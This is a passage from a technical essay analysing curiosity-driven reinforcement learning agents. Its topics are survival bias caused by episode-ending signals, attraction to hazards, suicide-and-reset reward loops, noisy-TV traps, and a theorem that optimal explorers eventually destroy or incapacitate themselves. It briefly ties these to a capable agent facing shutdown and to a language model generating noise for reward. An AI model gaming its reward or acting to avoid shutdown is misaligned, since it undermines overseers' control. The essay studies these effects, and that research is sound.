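Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, have run into the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for it in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the second version and badly on the first, so a good score on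 only one version may only reflect a bias.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows the effect in larger tasks. When rewards were always positive, agents failed to learn in any environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Agents with negative rewards did better in environments where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where there were other ways to end it, they finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could take either sign.

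None of these imitation agents was curiosity-only, but their failure under positive rewards suggests that a curiosity-only agent trained with the signal has a reason not to finish the job when finishing ends the episode.

Some curiosity methods let the experimenter choose the sign. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability*, pay an agent for observations that would take many steps to reach from anything it has already seen in the current episode. Their bonus is

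$$b = \alpha\,(\beta - C),$$

where $C$ runs from 0 for something unlike anything in the agent's memory to 1 for something very close to it, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\beta$ is an offset. With $\beta = 0.5$, familiar places earn a negative reward. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus never falls below zero. Savinov and colleagues note that the offset could bias episodes to be shorter or longer. They found that 0.5 works well when episodes have a fixed length and prefer 1 when the length can vary. So a number that looks like a technical detail can decide whether an agent's reward favours staying alive.

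The confound also weakens the 2017 Mario result. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward neglected the effect of the signal. Pathak and colleagues wrote that an agent dies if it falls into a pit 38% of the way through the level, and then receives no further rewards. This suggests that their training counted no rewards after death. If so, the agent would have had a reason to dodge enemies even if the start of the level had been as interesting as the rest.

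### Breakout and Pong

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal in their large-scale study, so a bias towards positive rewards can't explain why their agents survived. Breakout is their most detailed example. When the agent runs out of lives, the game replaces the broken wall, whose pattern is hard to predict, with the full wall that the agent has seen at the start of every game. The researchers conclude that the agent tries to stay alive to avoid returning to this uniform, predictable screen.

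This is probably part of the reason, but the discount factor limits how much it can explain. An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second and the agents chose an action every fourth frame, so 30 seconds is 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that far away counts for about 1% of its value. A Breakout player has several lives, and losing an early one leaves the wall as it was. Unless the remaining lives are very short, the restored wall is too far in the future to have much influence on whether the agent avoids that first miss. Something sooner must teach it to return the ball, and the obvious candidate is that a ball in play produces more prediction error than one that has just left the screen. The dull restart can better explain why the agent avoids losing its last life.

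Researchers wanted to know how much of the agents' behaviour in ordinary games came from facing an opponent that followed fixed rules, so they had one curiosity-driven network play both sides of two-player Pong. This made the score meaningless, and they tracked episode length instead.

The rallies eventually became so long that the Pong emulator malfunctioned. After a certain number of steps, it began cycling at random through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions, and the policy broke down. A sudden jump in the graph of episode length marks where this happened, so the lengths after it do not measure skill.

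Long rallies in Pong must come from the reward, since there is no opponent trying to win and no score to protect. But they are weak evidence that the agent avoids the start of the game. An episode ends when one side reaches 21 points, so after most misses the agent loses only a few moments of bouncing before the next serve. The simplest explanation is that a ball bouncing between two moving paddles keeps producing prediction error, and a miss interrupts it.

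These results don't show whether the agents avoid resets because the start gives little reward, or whether continued play gives a lot of reward and avoiding resets is a side effect. The reward an agent loses by dying depends on $r_f - r_s$, the frontier reward minus the restart reward, so a low restart reward and a high frontier reward have the same effect on behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change where a reset leads and keep the rest of the game the same.

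The agent already estimates future reward for every screen, so an easier check would be to compare its estimate just before a death with its estimate on the opening screen. A large drop would confirm that the agent expects less reward after a reset, and the size of the drop would show how much of its caution the reset can account for.

### Montezuma's Revenge with and without the signal

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of the end-of-episode signal. They trained curiosity-only agents on Montezuma's Revenge with either episodic novelty reward, which the learner stopped counting at game over, or non-episodic novelty reward, which it kept counting into the next game.

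The non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored higher on average than the episodic ones. They found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and the run that found 21 rooms used 0.999. The comparison is based on five runs per setting.

The team had expected this, and explained why using an imaginary player, Alice, who is attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably fail and lose the game, but her curiosity will be well rewarded if she succeeds. If a game over ended all her future reward, she might never try. Her actual loss is having to replay the opening, which is presumably less interesting to her by now.

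Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that staying on safe ground is worth 50, reaching the secret room is worth 80, and failing means death. Without the signal, failure is still worth 21.5 to the agent, so the attempt is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about 49% of the time. With the signal, failure is worth nothing, so the chance of success must exceed 62.5%. An agent trained with the signal would turn down every gamble whose chance of success falls between those two figures, and Montezuma's Revenge has many of them.

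The discount factor also matters. At 0.999, the frontier in the worked example is worth 500, and an agent that dies and repeats the same dull 100 steps loses about 43, or 9% of the total. At 0.99, the loss is 57%. With the signal, the agent loses everything when it dies at either discount factor. A longer horizon therefore reduces the relative loss from ordinary deaths, but it also lets the agent pursue rooms that are further away, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

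The end-of-episode signal does not make curious agents look better in every game. It does in Breakout, where long survival and a high score go together. In Montezuma's Revenge, where new rooms lie behind deadly obstacles, agents trained with the signal found fewer rooms. Extra caution may have caused the difference, but this is an inference, because Burda and colleagues did not report how often the agents died.

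When the team added the game's score to the reward, agents still found more rooms when novelty was counted across episodes, but the gap was smaller than for curiosity-only agents and average scores were similar. The researchers suggest that the score helped to preserve useful behaviour. In this setting, raising the discount factor for novelty from 0.99 to 0.999 made performance worse, which they acknowledge is at odds with the curiosity-only result. How much it helps to count novelty across episodes, and even the best horizon, may therefore depend on whether an agent also has a task.

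### Bodies that must stay upright

Groth and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on prediction error alone. It spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes, about 2% of its training, learning to balance. The team dates this phase by a steep rise in the humanoid's scores on walking tests, although it was not rewarded for walking during training. Episodes could last 10 seconds but ended early if the humanoid tilted too far.

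Groth and colleagues attribute the humanoid's balancing to episode length, because the robot can accumulate more reward the longer it stays up. They cite the 2017 Mario work as an earlier case and describe avoiding "death" as a natural by-product of curiosity with a positive reward. They present this confound as a helpful feature of the method. The reward in their system lies between 0 and 1, so an extra step can never reduce the total. A constant positive reward in place of curiosity would also have given the humanoid a reason to learn balance.

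Other explanations also fit. The robot always starts in a standing position, which its model learns early, so a fall returns it to a state it can already predict. It also has to stay upright to try anything else. One run on one simulated robot can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same study, a robot arm's episodes ended at a fixed time whatever it did, and its behaviour still went through several stages, so curiosity can produce varied behaviour without the threat of an early ending.

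Savinov and colleagues ran the control that the humanoid experiment lacks. They trained a simulated four-legged ant and rewarded it only for novelty in the view from a camera mounted on its body. The episode ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the ant's centre of mass rose above a height of 1.0 or dropped below 0.2. They compared this ant with one that received a reward of 1 at every step and one that received no reward.

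The constant reward is a strong incentive to survive. In this experiment the offset and scale were both 1, so the curious ant could never earn more than 1 per step. The ant with the constant reward survived longer than the ant with no reward, but it hardly moved. On a measure of floor cells visited, averaged over 30 runs, it scored 1.7, compared with 1.4 for the ant with no reward and 5.0 for the curious ant.

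The incentive to survive can explain why a curious ant stays on its feet, but not why it walks around. Any claim that curiosity taught an agent to survive should include a comparison with an agent that earns a constant reward for each step, which most of the well-known demonstrations lack.

### Resets that lead somewhere new

If agents avoid resets because the start is dull, an interesting start should change their behaviour. The RND team describes how a rewarding start could cause problems with an ordinary score. If the learner counted points across episodes, an agent could collect some points near the beginning, end the game deliberately, and repeat the cycle for ever, because those points are worth the same on every visit. Curiosity reward normally protects against this loop, because each restart makes the opening more predictable and the next restart less rewarding.

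That protection disappears if each reset wipes the agent's memory of what it has seen. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) describes such a case. Its method divides the game into a grid and rewards the agent for reaching new cells, normally clearing the grid when a game ends. One variant also cleared the grid each time the agent lost a life. Videos suggested that the agents had fallen into a loop of making "suicidal leaps" that earned novelty reward, dying, and earning reward for the same cells again. These agents never scored. The method adds its novelty bonus to the game's points, so the agents were not driven by curiosity alone, but the loop came from the bonus.

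Such loops are attractive because a reset that is quick to repeat doesn't have to be very rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single death in the worked example has to bring in 28.5 of extra reward to make up for the dull restart. If the agent can die every 10 steps, however, a reward of only about 4.8 per death is worth as much as staying at the frontier forever.

Other methods also renew part of their reward at each reset. In *Never Give Up* (2020), the short-term memory starts empty in every episode, so the opening of a game is worth exploring again. The explanation that agents avoid resets because the start is boring therefore applies much less to methods with this kind of memory than to RND and ordinary prediction error, whose models retain what they learned in earlier episodes.

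A stricter test would leave the memory alone and change the environment, so that each death led to a level the agent had never seen. Two experiments by Savinov and colleagues come close. In the first, curiosity-only agents explored 3D mazes with a new layout and new wall textures in every episode, but each episode lasted a fixed two minutes, so the agents could not reach the next maze sooner. In the second, the ant described above could end its episode by falling. Each new episode put it at a random place on a floor with freshly chosen textures, drawn from a set of 190. But the learner added up reward only within an episode, so reward from the next floor could not encourage the ant to fall.

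A proper test needs a reset that the agent can cause, a new level after the reset, and a learner that counts the reward found there. If the boring-start explanation is right, these agents should come to avoid death less than agents that always return to the same level. If agents keep playing mainly because play itself gives high reward, starting them in a new level should make less difference.

If the levels were random, the effect of resets would probably depend on the type of curiosity. A forward model cannot predict the first screen of a random level from the last screen of the previous one, so every reset would produce a large error that training could not remove, much like a television that changes to a random channel. RND makes no such prediction, so its reward for resets should fade once its predictor has learned what the levels have in common. A forward-model agent might therefore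 keep seeking resets long after an RND agent had stopped.

If resets led to unfamiliar starting points, dying would be more rewarding than surviving for some agents, even with the same reward formula. Some agents die often even when the start stays the same, because hazards can themselves be rewarding. For a capable agent facing shutdown, the corresponding question is what its learning algorithm treats as happening next.

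## Why the same agents go near danger

A curiosity-only agent may look careful because it avoids game over, which would return it to familiar states that give little reward. Its reward has no penalty for harm, so it may approach a hazard that offers enough novelty or prediction error.

A variation on the earlier worked example shows this. The discount factor is again 0.99 and familiar ground gives a reward of 0.05 a step, so an agent that stands on a familiar ledge for ever collects 5 in total. Beside the ledge is a moving skull. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 a step for ten steps next to it, always dies at the end, and then needs ten steps over familiar ground to get back. Without an end-of-episode signal at death, repeating this cycle for ever would be worth about 28.6 if the rewards held steady. With the signal, a single visit to the skull would be worth 4.8 and no later reward would count,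 so staying on the ledge would be slightly better.

### Skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues report that their agent in Montezuma's Revenge often settled into interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall, another Atari game with many hazards.

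This agent was rewarded for the game's score as well as for novelty. The researchers capped the score reward at 1 point per step and gave it twice the weight of the novelty bonus. They also made dying less of a setback by continuing to count novelty reward after a game over and by not ending the episode when the agent lost a life.

The score probably mattered less to the hazard play than its weight suggests. The play began once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, which the researchers judged from its estimate of future points. An agent that expects no more points has none to lose, so the bonus probably drove most of its behaviour by then. But the score had helped bring the agent there. According to OpenAI's own account of the work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, curiosity drives the agent to find new rooms and the score drives it to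 return to them later in training.

Pitfall is a clearer example because the RND agent still interacted with hazards there, even though it never found a positive reward. Its final average was −3 points.

All of this comes from watching the agent. Burda and colleagues don't report how often the pattern appeared, how long it lasted, or how their curiosity-only agents behaved around the same skulls.

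### Why rare states pay

Burda and colleagues write that the pattern "might be related" to the difficulty of reaching dangerous states, which makes them rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience. This explanation fits the way RND rewards unfamiliar screens.

Hazards are also hard to stay in, so they stay novel for longer than other unfamiliar places. Suppose an agent has visited both a ledge and the air above a skull 1,000 times. A visit to the ledge lasts 100 steps and a jump over the skull lasts 5. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ novelty bonus, the bonus per step is about 0.003 on the ledge and about 0.014 during the jump, more than four times as much. The agent would need another 19,000 jumps before the two bonuses were equal.

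The skull, the laser gates and the bridges are all dangerous, but they also all move or change, which is an alternative explanation that the paper doesn't test. A rolling skull keeps changing its position relative to the player, which produces many more distinct screens than an empty ledge does. The agent might interact just as much with a harmless moving object. A version of the game in which touching the skull had no effect would help to separate the two explanations.

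An agent rewarded for forward-model error may have another reason to stay near hazards. A difference of a few pixels there decides whether the next screens show a successful jump or a death, so the model needs a lot of data to predict them.

The RND paper also plots the bonus over a single episode, the first in which the agent picked up a torch, after passing through 17 rooms. The researchers matched many of the spikes in the bonus to events. Eight came at narrow escapes from an enemy, three at difficult obstacles, and four when the agent lost a life, though one of those four coincided with picking up an object. The large spike at the end came from the torch, which was new to the agent. The smaller ones came from events the agent had met several times but that were still fairly rare.

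The agent received extra reward around the moment it lost a life, so an agent can get reward from a hazard whether or not it escapes. Dying may still have reduced its total reward, because the spike was brief and the setback lasted longer. A plot of one episode can't show which effect was larger.

The plot also suggests that it would be hard to remove the attraction to hazards without losing useful exploration. The bonus rose as the agent got past the deadly obstacles between rooms. An agent that avoided every rare and risky screen would not have reached the torch.

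### Lava beside ice

The Atari evidence comes from agents driven by both curiosity and a score. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted deaths among agents that explored a grid with walls, lava and ice without a task reward. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode, and ice makes it slip, so its moves have random results. The agent starts in the upper right corner and can turn left, turn right or move forward. To leave the corner, it must pass through a gap between walls and lava. It can reach a larger area at the bottom right by a short cut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

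The team compared a novelty bonus with two other intrinsic rewards, information gain and empowerment. Information gain is how much the agent expects its model to change, and empowerment is how much the agent's actions determine what happens next. The team also tried the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment.

The simpler agents were tabular, meaning they kept a table of every position and direction and counted what followed each action. Each agent ran for 10,000 steps, in five random rounds. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept going back to the ice to learn its random effects and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent never died because it stayed where it started.

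The information-gain agent went near the lava because it was drawn to the ice beside it, whereas the RND agent seems to have been drawn to the skulls themselves. The way the tabular model learns helps explain the attraction to ice. The model gives so much weight to experience that one observation of an ordinary floor tile raises the estimated probability of the observed outcome to about 99%, leaving little to learn. Suppose an ice tile sends the agent one of two ways with equal odds. After ten visits, the next one still shifts the estimated odds by four or five percentage points, and after 100 visits by about half a point. The ice therefore stays informative much longer than the floor, and every visit to it risks a slide into the lava.

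The empowerment agent's perfect record is weak evidence of caution. Before the agent has tried anything in a place, its model makes the same prediction for every action there, so it calculates that it has no control and gets no reward. In a familiar spot, the three actions lead to three different results, which earns it a reward of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, at every step. The agent therefore has a reason to stay put even if there is no lava nearby, and it did not need to learn that lava is deadly to avoid it.

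The agent that received the sum of the two rewards discovered most of the grid and moved away from uncontrollable places once it recognised them. It discovered more states per death than the information-gain agent. That ratio is a sensible way to compare agents that restart after each death, but it would be a poor measure for an agent with only one life, because a high ratio doesn't mean that the agent avoids dying.

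The second set of agents used DreamerV3, which learns a world model from images, and trained for a million steps. The empowerment agent explored the whole corner room but still didn't get through the gap. Combining the rewards helped again, though less than it had with the tabular agents. The advantage of combining them may therefore depend partly on the table of states that the researchers wrote for the tabular agents. DreamerV3 has to learn its own representation of states, and the estimates of information and control both depend on that representation.

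Mantiuk and colleagues then varied danger and randomness separately. They built four kinds of grid, harmful or harmless and predictable or random, trained the DreamerV3 agents in each on intrinsic reward alone, and tested them on new layouts with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain did better in the predictable grids, while empowerment, a reward for control, did better in the random ones. Combined rewards generally did as well as either reward alone, or better. In predictable grids the empowerment agents kept to a "comfort zone" far from walls and lava or close to the start, but in random grids they kept moving, because standing still no longer kept them in control.

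The researchers point out that such simple grids leave out the challenges of open-ended worlds. Five rounds per tabular agent is also a small sample. The contrast between an agent that never left its starting place and one that repeatedly slid into lava is large enough to be reliable even with so few rounds, but smaller differences between the rewards may not be.

A designer can also use prediction error to keep an agent away from danger. The driving system in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how far its world model's prediction missed, as a curiosity-only agent does, but doesn't pay the agent for the error. The error sets a safety threshold instead:

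$$\tau_t = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}),$$

where $C_t$ is the prediction error and $\rho$ rescales it against recent values. A large error lowers the threshold, so the system is more likely to intervene. In an unfamiliar situation, the same number that would draw a curiosity-only agent closer makes this car more careful.

### A theorem about agents that try everything

A grid-world agent that slides into lava starts again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents in an environment that never resets. At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its value $V$ is a weighted average of its future rewards, so $V$ also lies between 0 and 1.

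Their theorem is about agents that are certain to learn to act well wherever they find themselves. An agent following policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi}\big)=0$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Here $V^*$ is the best value that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position. This is less demanding than it looks, because an agent that has fallen into a trap also meets the condition. Its prospects are bad, but no other policy would do better from inside the trap.

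Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or become permanently unable to do so. If the event is the agent's destruction, it either gets destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

The proof first shows that the agent must repeat every possible course of action infinitely often, as long as the chance to do so keeps coming up. Suppose the agent jumps off a cliff a few times and then gives up jumping for good. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it one more jump brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent is required to do well in every computable world, including this one, so it can't give up jumping.

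If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never be sure and might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

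The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent can never reach a state where its reward stays near the maximum forever. An agent in such a state could safely stop exploring. The researchers add that the result holds even without this assumption for the three best-known agents of this kind, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. For agents that only have to be optimal on average over time, they proved a slightly weaker version, which requires the opportunity for destruction to keep coming up in a fixed share of the agent's steps.

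This result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish whether destruction comes after an hour or after a billion years. "Incapacitated" is also a broad label. It would cover even an agent that had somehow made itself indestructible, although nobody would call that agent harmed. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of ability before it could no longer reach any means of destroying itself. That seems right for most ways this could happen, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

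Doing well in every computable world is also a demanding requirement, and a designer can reasonably drop it. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable worlds by their probability and maximises expected reward, does not meet this requirement and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the moment never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should try it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the moment will ever come has dropped to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop trying, even though it has not learned whether the moment will come.

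The researchers also built an agent called Mentee, which uses curiosity to decide when to ask for help rather than where to go. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outscored both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of its steps. Mentee may still walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

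### Does the theorem reach agents that seek only knowledge?

The theorem doesn't directly cover a curiosity-only agent, because asymptotic optimality concerns reward from the environment, which such an agent ignores. It is still relevant because BayesExp and Inq explore in bursts, during which they act to gain as much information as possible. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent that only explored this way would destroy itself even sooner.

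In theory, however, an ideal knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows this for an agent that maximises the information it expects to gain about which world it is in. The agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, so it need not fall into a trap to find out about it.

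This agent has a good reason to avoid traps, since it would soon have nothing more to learn in one. A Mario agent avoids a dull opening level for the same reason, but a trap is dull permanently. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats death as a state with zero reward and shows that idealised agents avoid it if their rewards are positive and seek it if their rewards are negative. Expected information gain is never negative, so an agent rewarded only for gaining information has no reason to prefer death.

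The proof by Cohen and colleagues also seems to fail for such an agent, because it needs a possible world in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent whose initial uncertainty is finite has only a finite amount to learn, so no world can provide information at the maximum rate forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes knowledge-seeking agents as strongly asymptotically optimal, but the value there is the agent's own knowledge, and the result covers only deterministic computable worlds, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires optimality in random worlds as well.

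BayesExp may be more reckless than a pure knowledge-seeker because it explores in limited bursts. As Leike and Hutter describe it, BayesExp starts a burst when enough information is available and then seeks information for a limited number of steps. A trap at the end of a burst barely reduces the information gained in that burst, even though it ends all later learning. A pure knowledge-seeker with a long horizon takes that lost learning into account. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, and neither paper tests it.

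Even an ideal agent's caution depends on its beliefs. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also shows that surviving a risk makes a Bayesian agent more confident that its world is safe. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge is equally likely to be safe or to kill one traveller in ten. After 20 safe crossings, it puts the chance that the bridge is dangerous at only about 11%. The update is correct, but crossing can only make the agent more willing to cross again, because it can't update its beliefs after dying.

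The agents in the Atari and grid experiments fall far short of this ideal. They learn the value of a place by visiting it, often dying there, and the training environment brings them back each time. An RND agent that has jumped over the skull thousands of times has learned the consequences of dying in a game where the player returns, and nothing in that experience would teach it to behave differently where death is permanent.

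## Making and watching noise

An agent that keeps jumping over a skull gets less reward for each jump as its model learns what a jump looks like. Random events stay unpredictable, so their reward doesn't decline in this way, and an agent rewarded for prediction error has a lasting reason to stay near a source of randomness or create one. Researchers have seen agents do both, though most of those agents also had a task reward, and the most famous case is less extreme than its reputation suggests.

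### Why chance keeps paying

Suppose an agent can either toss a coin or walk down an unfamiliar corridor. If heads and tails are coded as 0 and 1, a model that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The corridor's error starts at 1.0 and halves every 100 visits, because the model can learn it. After 200 visits it equals the coin's error, and after 1,000 it has fallen to about 0.001.

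All the reward the corridor could ever give adds up to about 145, and the coin passes that total after 580 tosses.

The agent switches to the coin later when the maze has more corridors. With 50 corridors, it could spend 10,000 steps in them before the coin became the best option, not counting the steps spent walking between them. An agent may therefore look like a good explorer for most of an experiment before it settles on the noise, and a short experiment would miss the change.

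The coin also limits how far the agent will go for something new. In a fully predictable world an agent gains nothing by staying on familiar ground, so any new corridor is worth the walk. Beside the coin, each step of the walk costs 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, tossing for ever is worth 25. A fresh corridor is worth about 59 to an agent standing at its entrance, if every step inside counts as one visit. An agent $N$ steps away should leave the coin only if

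$$0.99^N \cdot 59.4 > 25,$$

which holds up to about 86 steps. The agent has no incentive to visit a corridor further away than that, although at first the corridor would give four times as much per step as the coin. A longer horizon helps less than one might hope. An agent that didn't discount at all would go about 117 steps, because the round trip costs 0.5 for each step of distance and the corridor gives only about 59 more than the coin before it drops to the coin's level.

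Which kind of randomness gives the most reward depends on the reward formula. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that when transitions are random, even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, which is its average surprisal. The agent will then seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. This holds exactly when the reward is surprisal, but most experiments use squared error, which rewards variance instead. A television that switches at random between a black and a white screen gives an average surprisal of about 0.69, while one that switches between 30 evenly spaced shades of grey gives 3.4. If black is 0 and white is 1, the average squared error is 0.25 for two screens and only 0.09 for 30 shades, so a squared-error agent prefers a few very different outcomes to many similar ones.

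### Three sources of noise

Unpredictability can reach an agent in three ways:

- Controllable noise comes from the agent's own action, as when it presses a button and a random channel appears. (A language model always has something like this to hand, since it can write incoherent text.)
- Background noise runs whatever the agent does, like static on a screen or leaves in a breeze.
- Apparent noise follows rules that the model can't learn, because the observation leaves something out or the network is too weak.

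*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes background noise, such as a television that is already on, from controllable noise, such as a television that the agent accidentally switches on with a remote control. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) divides background noise into noise that is the same everywhere, such as random dots over the agent's whole view, and noise that depends on the state of the world, such as a visible object that moves at random.

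An agent can go and watch noise only if the noise has a location. Noise that covers the whole view adds the same average reward wherever the agent stands, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

A process can look random to a model without being random. Suppose a lamp lights on every seventh press of a button, and nothing on the screen shows the count. Anyone who kept count could predict the lamp perfectly, but a model that sees only the screen can do no better than predict a one-in-seven chance on each press. Its squared error will average about 0.12 per press, however long it trains. The simulated agent in the Stanford playroom could have exploited a similar flaw, because the images didn't show how hard it was pressing an object into the floor.

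### Why guessing the action filters only some noise

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues learns its features by predicting which action the agent took between two observations. This training doesn't favour encoding background noise, such as moving leaves, but it does favour encoding noise the agent controls, because that noise is a clue to the action. If the picture on a television has changed, the agent probably pressed the button that changes the channel, and if it hasn't, the agent did something else. The network encodes each observation separately before comparing the two, so its features must carry enough of the picture to tell one channel from another. The forward model then has to predict those features for the next channel, which it can't do because the channels are random, and the resulting error adds to the agent's reward.

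Both *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) and *Curiosity in Hindsight* describe this weakness. The filter may also fail to remove all background noise, because encoding that noise doesn't help the network but isn't penalized either.

Savinov and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in randomly generated 3D mazes, where the agent earned 10 points each time it reached a goal. Random pixels filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one version the pattern changed at every step, and in the other it changed only when the agent used a special action. The table gives average points over 30 runs. The plain agent, trained with PPO, had only the goal reward. The "oracle" agent also had a reward for covering ground, calculated from its true position, so noise could not affect that reward.

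| Level and agent | No noise | Noise runs by itself | Noise changes on the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: plain | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Easier: ICM | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Easier: oracle | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| Harder: plain | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Harder: ICM | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Harder: oracle | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

The ICM agent did almost equally badly whether it made the noise or the noise ran by itself. If ICM's features removed background noise and nothing else affected the result, the agent should have done much better in the second case.

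Much of the loss, however, had nothing to do with curiosity. The oracle agent lost about a third of its points, though its bonus contained no noise, and the plain agent lost more than half on the easier level. The noise covered a quarter of the image that the policy learned from, and ICM filters noise only from the features used to compute the reward. On the harder level, the plain agent lost nothing to noise that ran by itself, while the ICM agent lost almost half its points, so part of that loss probably came through the curiosity reward. This comparison is less firm because the plain agent reached few goals there even without noise.

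In another version, the special action swapped in a random picture of an animal. When the number of pictures rose from 3 to 30 on the easier level, the ICM agent lost 3.1 points and the plain agent lost 3.0, so ICM can't have caused the extra drop.

### The television in the maze

The noisy television began as a thought experiment. OpenAI's Harri Edwards told Quartz, in *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, that the idea of letting an agent flip through channels came from that experiment. OpenAI compares an agent trapped by the television to a gambler at a slot machine.

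In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a 3D maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned 1 point for reaching the goal. Agents with only the goal reward did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

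The team then added a television to the maze and an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically for agents with random features and for those with ICM-style features, as one would expect if agents can control the noise. But some of the longer runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

Savinov and colleagues later described the agent in Burda and colleagues' television experiment as learning to switch channels forever instead of moving. In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) wrote that the agent with a remote control eventually stays in front of the television for good. That is a fair prediction for an agent with nothing else to gain, but Burda and colleagues measured how often agents reached the goal and didn't report how long any agent spent at the television.

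An agent that reaches the goal once every 100 steps gets an average reward of about 0.01 per step from it, so the goal is the better choice if changing the channel gives less than that on average. In the runs that recovered, the curiosity reward may have become small by comparison, or the agent may have learned the route to the goal before it learned to use the television. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

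A curiosity-only agent has no such counterweight, and Burda and colleagues didn't test one in this maze. They built the maze because they hadn't seen such a trap in their games, where most of the agents were curiosity-only.

Even a small number of channels does not prevent this kind of trap. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that an agent may have seen every show on every channel and still be surprised by each change, because it has to guess which one comes next. A forward model's best guess for 30 equally likely channels is the average of all 30, and its error never shrinks. By contrast, a novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls to about 0.1 after 3,000 random changes, when the agent has seen each channel about 100 times.

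### Firing at the walls

Savinov and colleagues found a less controlled version of the noisy television by accident. Their mazes used a standard set of nine actions, one of which fires a laser-like gadget. Firing doesn't help an agent find a goal, but the ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition.

The team first noticed the firing in levels that also rewarded reaching goals, where the ICM agent still outscored plain PPO. In the harder version of the maze without doors, it averaged 11.2 points against 8.6, and with doors it averaged 2.7 against 1.5. The team's own method, a bonus for observations that are hard to reach from those in memory, scored far higher in both.

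The researchers then removed the goal reward, making this one of the few noise experiments with curiosity-only agents. They scored each agent by how many grid cells it visited in a two-minute episode. The ICM agent scored 72, plain PPO, which had no reward to learn from, scored 191, and the team's own method scored 475. On video, the ICM agent's firing was even more prominent than before.

Its coverage also rose early in training and then fell. The coin and the corridor would produce the same pattern. Moving around gives the most prediction error at first, but the model can learn to predict what a maze looks like from one step to the next, and the agent is left with whatever the model still gets wrong.

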